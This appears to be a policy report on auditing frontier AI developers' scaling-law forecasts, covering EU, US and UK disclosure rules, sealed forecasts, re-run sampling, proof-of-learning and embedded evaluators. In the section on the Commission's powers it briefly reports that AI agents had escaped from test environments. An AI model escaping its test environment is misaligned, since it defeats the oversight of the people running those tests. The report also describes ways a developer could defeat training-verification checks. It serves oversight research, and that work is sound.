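Suppose a regulator scores developers' past forecasts, which they registered as ranges that should contain the result 90 per cent of the time. If it scores three large runs and objects if any result falls outside its range, it will wrongly object to 27 per cent of accurate developers and pass 34 per cent of developers whose ranges hold only 70 per cent of the time. With 40 independent forecasts and up to seven misses allowed, these error rates fall to about 4 and 6 per cent. But most of the 40 would have to come from smaller runs, which are a weaker test of extrapolation, and forecasts from one ladder tend to miss together, so they are not fully independent. A regulator should also check the scores for each period, because the banks' forecasts did well on average but badly in the crisis years.

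The bank evidence is a reason not to penalise forecasting errors alone, because a company can decide that a later penalty is worth paying. Punishing concealment, such as an unregistered run or a missing result, and collecting the fines is safer. If a developer's forecast can reduce its safety obligations, a minimum requirement based on a public formula would limit the gain from an optimistic forecast, although the 72.5 per cent floor used for banks has no special meaning for AI.

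Interest rates on the German loans reflected risk better than the figures that banks reported to supervisors. Developers, too, have reasons to slant their forecasts to suit the audience. They may want investors to expect large gains from the next model and regulators to expect small ones. An inspector could therefore compare the forecast submitted to the regulator with the one that managers used to approve the training budget.

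### How scaling evidence differs

All these safeguards work better when people agree on what to measure, can measure it often and are testing something that stays the same.

| Object of the test | Agreed measure | Number of observations | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | An outcome fixed before the trial | Often hundreds of patients per trial | The drug stays the same for decades |
| Bank's trading model | Daily profit or loss | About 250 a year | Markets and models change |
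| Car | Emissions per mile | As many journeys as testers can afford | A model stays on sale for years |
| Aircraft | Compliance with detailed safety standards | Many simulator sessions and test flights | Designs last for decades |
| Frontier training recipe | None; loss depends on the text, and ability on the test | Few large runs | Developers may change it within months |

A regulator could choose its own measure, such as loss on a fixed collection of private text, and accept that it captures only part of what matters. Rapid change is harder to handle. If developers replace their recipes as quickly as Marin replaced Delphi's, a scaling law that takes a regulator a year to review will often have been abandoned by then. The regulator should therefore keep scoring the developer's forecasting team and methods as recipes change, much as supervisors keep scoring a bank whose portfolio changes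 every day.

Failed scaling predictions are also harder to notice than failures in these other industries. Outsiders could see that aircraft had crashed and borrowers had defaulted, and they could measure Volkswagen's exhaust. They may see no sign that a training run missed its predicted loss.

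## What AI laws oblige developers to disclose about training runs

A regulator that can't tell from outside that a scaling forecast was wrong needs a legal right to ask about it. The EU, California and New York all require frontier developers to disclose some information about their models, but none lists scaling ladders, failed runs or fitted scaling laws among the required disclosures. The EU's AI Act comes closest because it gives the European Commission a general power to demand information. The Commission first used that power in August 2026, to ask about other matters.

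### The EU's compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the day the model meets this threshold or the developer learns that it will. The duty can therefore arise before training ends, and the Commission's *General FAQ* describes it as a duty to notify while developing the model. The notice only has to show that the model meets the threshold, so one compute figure may be enough.

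Even that figure depends on how the developer counts. Counting only active parameters, the better method, puts DeepSeek V3 below the threshold, but counting all of them puts it six times above. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the Commission's research centre, compares estimates based on hardware with estimates based on parameters. It finds that complex architectures make estimation difficult and that the field needs standard methods.

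A developer can also contest the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the threshold suggests. It might submit a scaling law to show that a model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP is much less capable than the most advanced models. The Commission should then ask for the whole ladder of training runs behind the scaling law, since a low forecast would reduce the developer's obligations, much as low risk estimates reduced banks' capital requirements.

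The threshold may soon change. The European Commission lists it as "currently under review". The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code for the most advanced models assumed that the code would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they cite estimates that hundreds of models could exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years.

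### Documentation, frameworks and model reports

Annex XI of the EU AI Act sets out the technical documentation that developers must keep up to date and give to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this includes the model's architecture and number of parameters. The annex also covers the amount and origin of the training data, the compute and time used for training, and the results of evaluations. Together these would give the parameter count (N), amount of data (D) and compute (C) for the finished model, and so one point on a scaling curve.

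One item in Annex XI could make developers disclose their use of scaling laws, because it requires them to describe their key design choices and the reasons and assumptions behind them. Model size is a key design choice, and a developer that chose it from a scaling law would have to mention that law to give an honest reason. But the developer might satisfy the annex just by stating that small experiments supported the choice, since the annex doesn't require it to disclose the experiments.

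The Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply. Its safety chapter requires each company that signs to produce a safety framework and a report on each model. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the model report is due before release and covers risks, safeguards, the model's behaviour and external evaluations. A developer can cover all of these topics without including a scaling ladder.

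The framework comes closer to scaling evidence because it must contain a forecast. The company must estimate when it will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing models, and state its assumptions and uncertainties. It can give the estimate as a range of dates or a probability distribution. It must confirm the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model, and record every later change with a date and version number. The AI Office could therefore compare old forecasts with what happened.

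These forecasts concern risk tiers, though, and a company may base them on surveys or on estimates produced jointly with other developers, so it can meet the requirement without revealing anything about its own scaling ladder. The code also says that the AI Office will treat information about future developments as subject to change, so a company is unlikely to breach the code by getting a date wrong.

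Companies that sign must also run light tests at chosen points during development, and they may define those points by training compute. The tests could yield a series of scores from a single large run, which would show how the model improved during training but not whether smaller runs had predicted the result.

### The Commission's powers since August 2026

Developers of general-purpose models have had these duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may require developers to supply the documentation described above, or "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance".

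The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but Borak (2026) had already reported the requests on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. More than 30 companies received one. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said about 10 companies were asked about safety and about 20 about copyright and training data.

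The AI Office titled the letters "Simple request for information", which leaves some doubt about whether companies must answer them. Mondaq explains that, under the part of the Act on AI systems, a company can ignore a "simple" request. Article 91 makes no such exception for general-purpose models, and the German press agency dpa, in Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), also describes the requests as binding.

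Lawyers' accounts also differ on the maximum fine for failing to answer a request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives 1 per cent of worldwide turnover or €7.5 million. Mondaq gives 3 per cent or €15 million, which matches Article 101 as published in 2024. That article lists unanswered requests and misleading replies alongside other breaches. Lawfare calculates that 3 per cent of Alphabet's turnover would exceed €9 billion.

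None of the known questions concerns scaling. Virkkunen told reporters that the Commission's safety requests asked companies how they used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored models after release, according to the Portuguese news site ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which AI agents had escaped from test environments. The companies had sent it incident reports, but Virkkunen said it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. A regulator that received information about a few training runs at a time would also lack an overall picture.

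If the answers are inadequate, the Commission can evaluate a model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) lets it demand the model's weights (its parameters), source code and access to the infrastructure that hosts it. This access may match or exceed what the developer's own staff have. With the weights, the Commission could measure a closed model's loss on text of its choosing, which other outsiders can't do.

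A scaling ladder is harder to obtain this way because it consists of other, smaller models. Ladder runs typically use 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 that the Commission treats as a sign of a general-purpose model, so they create no duties of their own. The Commission would have to request them as information about the large model. Abandoned large runs are a harder case because the Act may not cover a model that never reached the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the same question about models that escape during testing.

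### The United States and the United Kingdom

For about 15 months, the US had a federal reporting duty that applied before a training run was complete. Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, directed the government to collect information on current and planned training of models above 10^26 FLOP, along with security measures and safety test results. A registered forecast would describe planned training, though the order didn't mention forecasts. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office in January 2025, as Caputo notes.

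California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. Developers with annual revenue over $500 million must publish a safety framework and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally, usually every three months, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The law doesn't require them to publish a model's total training compute, so the public learns only that it is above the threshold.

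New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and follows a similar pattern. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, and penalties go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028, and California adopted laws on AI auditors in September 2026. An auditor checking whether a company follows its safety framework could examine scaling forecasts if the framework relies on them, but otherwise has little reason to open the training logs. A company that breaks the voluntary White House accord of 29 September 2026 faces no legal penalty.

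The UK's AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers. It has no regulation to enforce, as the EU code's drafters point out, yet it has recruited leading experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Developers can choose what to show it, including whether to share a full scaling ladder.

### How far each regime reaches

| Regime | What the developer hands over | Maximum penalty | Does it reach scaling evidence? |
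|---|---|---|---|
| EU notification | To the Commission, within two weeks: proof that the model meets the threshold | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No, only a compute figure |
| EU technical documentation | To the AI Office, on request: size, data, compute, design choices, evaluations | The same | Partly: the reasons for choosing a model size may mention a fit |
| EU Code of Practice | To the AI Office, before release: safety framework and model report | The same, if the developer breaches the underlying duty | Partly: dated forecasts of risk tiers, without the runs behind them |
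| EU information request | To the Commission, by its deadline: whatever it needs to assess compliance | The same | Possibly all of it, but the Commission is not known to have tried |
| US Executive Order 14110 | To the federal government: current and planned training, security, test results | None now; revoked in January 2025 | Planned runs, but not fits or small runs by name |
| California SB 53 | To the public and the state: framework, risk summaries, incidents | $1 million per violation | No |
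| New York RAISE Act | To the public and the state, from 2027: much the same | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
| Illinois and California audit laws | To auditors: what the audit requires | Set by each state | Only if the audit covers forecasts |
| White House accord | What the company chooses | None | No duty to hand anything over |
| UK AI Security Institute | What the company agrees to share | None | Only by agreement |

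### A model information request

Under Article 91, a request from the Commission must state its legal basis, its purpose, the information wanted, the deadline and the possible fines. The purpose needs the most care, because the Commission needs a regulatory reason to ask for scaling evidence. It could write that it needs the information "to assess whether the provider's analysis of systemic risk rests on a complete and accurate account of how its models scale". That ties the request to Article 55, which requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them and to assess and mitigate the risks.

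In the table, a basis is "express" if the law or the code names the item, and "arguable" if the Commission would have to show that it needs the item to assess compliance.

| Item to supply | Legal basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Training compute of the final run, how the provider calculated it, and the separate total for experiments | Express for the final run (Article 52, Annex XI); arguable for experiments |
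| 2. Total and active parameters, training tokens, and how many tokens are repeats | Mostly express (Annex XI); arguable for repeats |
| 3. The number of training runs, finished or not, that used the same or an earlier version of the recipe and at least as much compute as the smallest run in the fit | Arguable (Article 91) |
| 4. For each of these runs: size, tokens, compute, final loss, learning rate, batch size, start date, and the reason if it stopped early | Arguable (Article 91), as support for the design choices in Annex XI |
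| 5. Every scaling law fitted to these runs, with unrounded parameters, the list of runs included and the fitting code | Arguable, on the same ground |
| 6. Every forecast of the final run's loss or abilities written before it began, including the one that managers used to approve the budget, with proof of its date | Express for estimates of risk tiers, if the company has signed the code; otherwise arguable |
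| 7. The final loss on the text used for the forecast, and all test scores recorded during training | Express for evaluation results (Annex XI); arguable for loss |
| 8. Access to the weights, so that the Commission can measure loss on its own text | Express (Article 92), by a separate decision |
| 9. A signed statement that the answers to items 3 to 6 are complete | Arguable, though Article 101 already penalises incomplete answers |

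If the Commission can get only a few items, the number of runs (item 3) and the dated forecasts (item 6) are the most useful. Both can fit on a page and reveal little about the training recipe.

A developer could object that none of the arguable items is "necessary", since the Commission can test the finished model for dangerous abilities without knowing how its loss was predicted. This objection is fairly strong for a model already on the market, but much weaker if the developer has itself relied on a forecast, for example to contest the threshold presumption or to estimate when it will reach the next risk tier. The Commission should therefore begin with such a case. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts could help, because Article 91 lets the Commission request information that the panel needs for its tasks.

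US states have no comparable power to request these items under SB 53, and the UK's institute has no statutory basis. They could use the same list as terms for voluntary cooperation.

### Secrecy, leaks, staff and cost

Developers will object that the list covers their most valuable trade secrets. A competitor could learn a good deal about how to train a frontier model from model size, token counts and learning rates together. Article 91 has no exemption for trade secrets, but Article 78 protects them by imposing a duty of confidentiality on the Commission and the outside experts it appoints. The implementing act also requires the Commission to check an expert's security procedures before appointing them, and to consider any contracts the expert has had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months.

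But legal duties can't undo a leak, and the enforcement procedure creates some of the risk. A company facing a fine may ask to see the Commission's file, which could contain competitors' documents. Normally only named outside advisers can read the unredacted versions, and they may use them only for that case and related legal proceedings. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold a document completely. To protect its material, a developer may have to justify each claim of secrecy and describe what it has blacked out. Otherwise the Commission may treat the material as not confidential.

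Collecting less would reduce the risk of a leak. The Commission could take copies of items 1, 3, 6 and 9, and inspect the run-by-run figures and fitting code on the developer's premises. It would then have no copy of those figures and code to reanalyse when a recipe changes or a better fitting method appears. For a frontier recipe less than a year old, the lower risk is probably worth that loss.

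Staffing is a more serious obstacle. Before the enforcement powers took effect, Agence Europe reported that 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The code's drafters wanted 100 in the safety unit and 200 across the office's work on the Act. The office has about 10 companies to question on safety, so it has about four safety staff for each, and they must also handle incidents, model reports and evaluations. The office can draw on outside help, including the 60 experts on the scientific panel and a lead scientific adviser appointed from Oxford, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

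Checking that a list of training runs is complete takes much more work than repeating a fit, which Besiroglu and colleagues did using one chart. An open letter to EU leaders, described by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, complains that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on what companies declare about themselves. It asks the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about compute and test results. Whistleblowers could reveal a hidden run through the AI Office's reporting tool, but the office can't count on one coming forward.

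The request should take companies little work if it stays narrow. A ladder as large as DeepMind's, with over 400 runs, would need about 3,200 values for item 4, and most developers log these automatically. Searching through every abandoned experiment would take far more work, so item 3 sets a minimum size. If the threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP and hundreds of models cross it, the Commission should request the full list only from companies that rely on a scaling forecast, and just items 1 and 2 from the rest. The code already allows simpler compliance for smaller firms.

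Requests for old forecasts could also discourage developers from writing down new ones. Companies that have signed the code can't stop writing forecasts completely, because their frameworks must contain timeline estimates with reasons. They could still keep forecasts of loss informal, or have lawyers edit them. But managers who approve a training run costing hundreds of millions of dollars will usually want a written prediction, so the budget papers are the best place to look for one.

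## Auditing a scaling claim when the training data and logs stay private

An auditor can test a scaling claim without publishing the data behind it, whether the audit is voluntary or required by law. The auditor specifies the claim, obtains a list of training runs and has the developer submit a sealed forecast. The auditor then refits the scaling law, retrains some of the small models, compares the forecast with the large model's final loss and publishes a verdict. Most of this needs only ordinary tools. It is much harder to prove that the list of runs is complete and that the developer trained the large model as it said.

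### Fixing the claim and listing the runs

The auditor first writes the claim in a form that a measurement could prove wrong. For example, a law fitted to runs of at most 10^22 FLOP might predict the final loss of a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, on a named text, to within 0.02. The claim must also state how the developer counts parameters and compute, which 15 of the 51 papers surveyed in *(Mis)Fitting* leave out. Writing the claim down first stops the developer from changing the test later, though it doesn't show that the law is correct. A developer can still mislead with a true but unimportant claim, such as one about a kind of text on which its models scale unusually smoothly, so the auditor should choose at least one of the test texts.

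The developer then lists every run that used the recipe or an earlier version of it, including abandoned runs. Unless some are left out, the list shows how many results the developer could choose from when it fitted the law. Compute accounting is one proposed check for omissions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes that a developer produce a receipt for every job, and that the receipts add up to the full capacity of its data centres. A gap could point to a hidden run.

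Compute accounting may expose a large hidden run, but it can't expose a hidden scaling ladder because the runs are too small. A run of 10^20 FLOP takes 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about two seconds at half speed, so a secret ladder of 60 such runs would take about two minutes. Developers could also disguise what a job did. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that they could hide the real model or data in harmless-looking files entering or leaving a cluster.

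Auditors therefore have to look for small runs by ordinary investigation. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends sampling logs at random, interviewing staff, and giving whistleblowers protected channels and rewards. These methods make it riskier for a developer to hide a series of small runs, but they can't prove that none exists.

### Sealing the forecast

Marin registered its forecasts in public. A developer that wants to keep its forecast secret until the run ends can use a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The developer writes the forecast in a file, adds a long random number, and puts the file through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters. It publishes the string before the run and keeps the file. After the run, it gives the file to the auditor, who applies the same function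 and checks that the string matches.

Changing 1.900 to 1.910 in the file would produce a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file that produces the original string. The random number prevents a competitor from discovering the forecast by computing the string for every plausible value and seeing which one matches.

A match proves that the file existed when the string appeared and that nobody has changed it since, but the developer may have sealed other files too. For example, a developer could seal five forecasts, at 1.86, 1.88, 1.90, 1.92 and 1.94, each with a margin of 0.01. Together they would cover every loss from 1.85 to 1.95, and the developer could later open only the one that came true. To prevent this, the auditor can keep a numbered register and accept only one forecast per run.

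The developer could also adjust the run to match the forecast, for instance by stopping when the loss reaches the predicted 1.900. The sealed file should therefore include the planned model size, number of tokens, learning-rate schedule and test text. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests a similar commitment to a run's data and settings at the start of training. If the developer seals its forecast after training starts, the auditor should record how much of the run the developer had already seen, since partial results make the final loss easier to predict.

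### Refitting the law and re-running small models

The auditor next fits the scaling law to the listed runs, using independent code on the developer's premises, and takes away only the results. This can show that the developer's scaling law follows from the listed figures, but not that the figures are true. Mlodozeniec and Frei found that equally good fits can give very different forecasts, so the auditor should calculate the full range of forecasts from such fits and seal it before the large run ends. If the developer's forecast falls well outside that range, the developer probably relied on something that isn't on the list.

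The auditor tests the figures by retraining some of the small models. The developer must commit to its list of runs before the auditor draws the sample, or it could prepare only the runs it expects the auditor to check. Suppose that 6 of 60 listed runs have false losses. Re-running 5 of the 60, chosen at random, would give a 42 per cent chance of catching at least one false loss. The chance would be 68 per cent with 10 re-runs and 92 per cent with 20.

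Twenty re-runs of 10^20 FLOP each would cost about $6,000, and twenty of 10^22 FLOP about $600,000, at the rate estimated earlier for public verification ($0.3 million per 10^23 FLOP). Re-runs never match the original exactly, even when the developer has been honest, so the auditor needs a few repeats with different random seeds to know how large a difference is suspicious.

Re-running the small models' training exposes made-up losses, but not models that the developer trained badly on purpose, since the same poor settings will give the same poor loss. Training the small models badly makes the returns to scale look steeper than they are. The auditor can check for this by tuning two or three of the small models independently and seeing whether the loss drops.

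### A forecast of 1.900 and a loss of 1.912

When the large run ends, the auditor opens the sealed file and measures the model's loss on the agreed text. A developer could cheat by letting that text into the training data, so the auditor should also test both the small models and the large one on newly written text.

As an invented example, suppose the sealed forecast was a loss of 1.900, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.880 to 1.920, and the measured loss is 1.912. The measured loss falls within the interval, so the forecast was a hit. If forecasting errors follow a normal distribution, the interval implies a standard deviation of about 0.012, and a forecaster with accurate intervals would be off by at least that much about a third of the time.

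The auditor may conclude that the developer fixed this forecast in advance and that the result fell inside the stated interval. One correct forecast is weak evidence that the developer's intervals are reliable. If the alternative is that its 90 per cent intervals contain the result only 70 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.7, or 1.29, which raises an auditor's confidence in the intervals from 50 to 56 per cent.

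With a narrower interval, from 1.890 to 1.910, the same loss would have been a miss. The reliable developer misses with probability 0.1 and the overconfident one with probability 0.3, so the belief that the developer is reliable would fall from 50 to 25 per cent. A miss therefore carries more weight than a hit, but it doesn't prove that the scaling law is bad, and certainly not that the developer is dishonest, because one in ten honest and accurate forecasts should miss.

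The interval from 1.880 to 1.920 is also wider than it looks, because it spans a factor of 16 in compute under Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit of the Chinchilla law. The re-fit formula predicts a loss of 1.900 for a compute-optimal model trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and a loss of 1.912 for slightly less than half that compute. The auditor should publish the interval's width in compute, because a developer can repeatedly make correct predictions by stating wide intervals.

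Neither a hit nor a miss shows what the model can do, or whether the law will hold for the next recipe.

### Publishing a verdict without the data

Brundage and colleagues want every audit report to state its scope, anything the auditor excluded and why, the level of assurance, the conclusions with any reservations, and the reasoning. In the example, a public verdict could consist of four statements:

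- The developer registered one forecast, before training began.
- The measured loss fell inside the 90 per cent interval, which spans a factor of 16 in compute.
- The auditor re-ran 20 of the 60 listed small runs and found no discrepancy larger than normal variation.
- The auditor could not confirm that the list was complete.

None of these reveals the model's size, data or training settings. Readers learn what a competent outsider concluded and must trust the auditor for the rest. A developer could still mislead them by having the last statement removed, or by commissioning several audits and releasing only the most flattering one. The auditor can prevent the second by announcing each audit when it begins. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an adverse conclusion, as financial auditors do.

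### Proving how the developer trained the large model

A developer whose training run missed its forecast could secretly train on extra data until the loss matched. No auditor can afford to repeat a frontier run to check for this, so researchers have looked for proofs that require less compute.

In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), the developer saves checkpoints, copies of the model's parameters, at intervals during training. A verifier reruns training between a few of these checkpoints and sees whether each run ends with nearly the same parameters. Fang, Jia and colleagues showed in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) that cheaters could defeat the method. They concluded that nobody can make it provably secure without a better theory of how deep learning works.

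*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) added two defences. First, the developer must derive the model's starting values and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing one document then changes the whole order, which makes it very hard to construct a false history for a finished model. Second, the verifier tests whether each checkpoint is unusually good at predicting the text it has supposedly just seen, since models briefly memorise recent data. With a 1 per cent sample of the data, these tests add about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training.

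Choi and colleagues tested this check on a model with 124 million parameters and on Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The check caught every published attack they tried, but it would miss a modest amount of extra data added in a few stretches of training. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning, and the verifier has to see the data, the parameters and the code. Developers can also pick a random number for each run to try several seeds, so a genuine record doesn't show that the run was the only attempt.

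A later paper, *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), describes an attack that adapts to the verifier's rules and got past proof-of-learning and Choi and colleagues' memorisation test in at least one setting each. The paper's own method compares gradients, the adjustments that training calculates at each step, and checks random stretches of training after the trainer has committed to a record. It stopped every attack tested and added 14.3 per cent to the computation. However, it was designed for customers who pay another company to fine-tune a model on the customers' own data. It doesn't keep that data private in a dispute, so it doesn't suit a frontier developer that wants to hide its data from the auditor.

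Secure computing environments might help auditors check a scaling claim while the training data and logs stay private. These are protected areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner can't read or alter, and which can certify what program ran. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses one to recompute sampled blocks of a fine-tuning run and compare them with the provider's records, allowing for small numerical differences. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried evaluations in such environments on H100 chips, but only with small systems not in commercial use. Su and colleagues point out that the hardware can have security holes.

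Shavit proposes that software built into the chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model parameters in memory. Inspectors would later check a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to supply a matching training record for each fingerprint. The two sides could check the record on a jointly trusted cluster with no outside connections, so the inspectors would never see the raw data. For an owner of 100,000 H100s, Shavit estimates that about 770 chip inspections a year would give a 90 per cent chance of catching a forbidden run well above 10^25 FLOP.

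Shavit's fingerprinting scheme would help to confirm the large run but not the ladder of smaller runs. His example assumes one fingerprint per chip every ten days. At the example's chip speed, a run of 10^20 FLOP takes 1.2 chip-days and has an 89 per cent chance of leaving no fingerprint. The scheme also needs security features that many existing chips lack, and Shavit presents it as an outline with unsolved problems.

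For now, an auditor is better off repeating small runs in full and monitoring the large run as it happens. Monitoring requires access during training, which depends more on contracts than on cryptography.

### Who could carry out the audit

Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for audits of safety and security claims. These audits would cover a scaling forecast if a company's safety case relied on it. The researchers describe their cost estimates as very uncertain.

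| Level | Estimated cost | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 | Use for a scaling claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | $300,000–600,000 | Available | Mostly takes the developer's account on trust |
| 2: moderate | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026, with investment | Can find selective reporting in the records it samples, but not undisclosed runs |
| 3: high | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 | Can find large undisclosed runs |
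| 4: very high | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 | Can find fairly small hidden runs, even if the developer actively deceives |

The refit, the sample of re-runs and the sealed forecast need roughly the second level. Confirming the list of runs needs at least the third level, which nobody offers yet. Several people behind the proposal work for evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research, which would benefit from demand for audits, but the proposal openly describes what each level would miss.

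It is difficult for auditors to stay independent in such a small field. Brundage and colleagues say that a lead auditor should own no shares in the audited company, and that payment must not depend on the findings. In other industries, an auditor's independence comes into question when one client provides more than 10 or 15 per cent of its fees. An AI auditor could hardly stay below that threshold because it would have only a handful of possible clients.

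Many people with the expertise to audit a scaling claim hold shares in frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues suggest hiring recent employees for narrow technical tasks under an independent lead auditor. In a scaling audit, someone who has trained large models could check whether the small models were badly tuned, while a statistician without financial ties to developers refits the scaling curve.

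One proposal for protecting confidentiality is modeled on company mergers, where a "clean team" examines a rival's secrets in an isolated room and takes no part in decisions those secrets could influence. Auditors who refit the scaling curve on the developer's premises could follow the same rules.

### What embedded evaluators have seen so far

In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during development. Apollo was itself preparing to do embedded evaluation. An evaluator who arrives just before release is also too late to witness forecasts being sealed.

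Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced on 15 October 2026 that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic said evaluators might need information it can't make public, such as information about compute and training. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, embedded evaluators at Anthropic would be able to observe training and talk to staff. That access would let them witness a sealed forecast and ask about missing runs.

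On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but judged that the arrangement gave them less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. He also reports that OpenAI later released data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so these data could be used to check old forecasts of loss, if OpenAI also produced the forecasts.

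Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought control over what evaluators publish, but Reuters reported that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not approve whole reports. The companies also discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, which would protect secrets but make it harder for one team to audit rival developers by the same method.

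Other ties could weaken the evaluators' independence. Anthropic pays Accenture, its first embedded evaluator, and already had a business partnership with it. Tom's Guide notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter against such commercial links. Two of three employees OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs over their contacts with evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says they broke rules on sensitive information. Whoever is right, staff who fear dismissal are less likely to tell an auditor about an unlisted training run.

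The teams are also small. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says that METR's six people can't audit a whole frontier laboratory. Auditing a single scaling claim is a much smaller job, with perhaps a few hundred runs to examine and one forecast to score. No embedded team is known to have tried this. The teams could start by asking each developer to seal a forecast for its next large run, which would require no new technology and reveal nothing about the training recipe.

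## Deciding whether scaling results should be published, shared in confidence or withheld

A confidential audit keeps a developer's scaling results from its rivals, but someone still has to decide whether those results should be secret. The developer can publish some and withhold others, because some would help rivals more. Advice on how to divide a compute budget can help a rival a great deal, while a record of how accurate the developer's past forecasts were helps very little.

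### The argument for withholding

The philosopher Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. A competitiveness hazard arises when a rival's knowledge weakens one's own position. A development hazard arises when progress in a field creates dangers whoever makes it. A company that hides a scaling law to protect its lead is guarding against a competitiveness hazard. The public has a reason to want the law hidden only if publishing it would also create a development hazard. The argument that it would has four premises:

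1. Scaling results tell rivals how to spend compute well.
2. Rivals who spend compute well build highly capable systems sooner.
3. Faster progress raises the risk of serious harm.
4. Secrecy delays progress by enough to matter.

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper shows that a scaling result can change how rivals train their models. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on 1.7 tokens per parameter, and Microsoft and Nvidia had trained a model with 530 billion parameters on about half a token per parameter. Eleven months after the paper, Meta released the first Llama models, the largest of which had 65 billion parameters and was trained on about 22 tokens per parameter. Scaling results that contain no advice on training can still encourage rivals to invest. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), early scaling laws helped to justify training GPT-3.

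The gain in speed was considerable, though the figures here are illustrative. Besiroglu and colleagues' re-fit implies that a compute-optimal model could have matched Gopher's predicted loss with about half of Gopher's compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, that saving equals about five months of growth. The model would also have had about 47 billion parameters instead of 280 billion, so it would have cost about a sixth as much to run. A developer that followed OpenAI's 2020 advice up to ten times Gopher's budget would have used 3.5 times as much compute as necessary, a loss of about nine months at the same growth rate.

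Whether faster progress raises risk is more disputed. Faster progress leaves less time for safety research and legislation, and it may help companies with weak safeguards catch up. But cheaper training also helps universities study safety. A developer that hides an efficient training recipe and uses it to train stronger models also speeds up progress. Bostrom suggests, using military technology as his example, that a leader may do better to advance only as fast as it must to keep an acceptable lead. If a developer keeps its results secret but doesn't limit its own pace in this way, the secrecy protects its lead more clearly than it protects the public.

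### How soon rivals would have found the Chinchilla result

OpenAI's advice stood for 26 months before DeepMind published its correction, although several companies were spending heavily on large models and had good reason to look for a better training method. PaLM, which another part of Google announced a week after DeepMind's paper, was trained on only 1.4 tokens per parameter. This suggests that rivals might have needed much longer to find the correction themselves.

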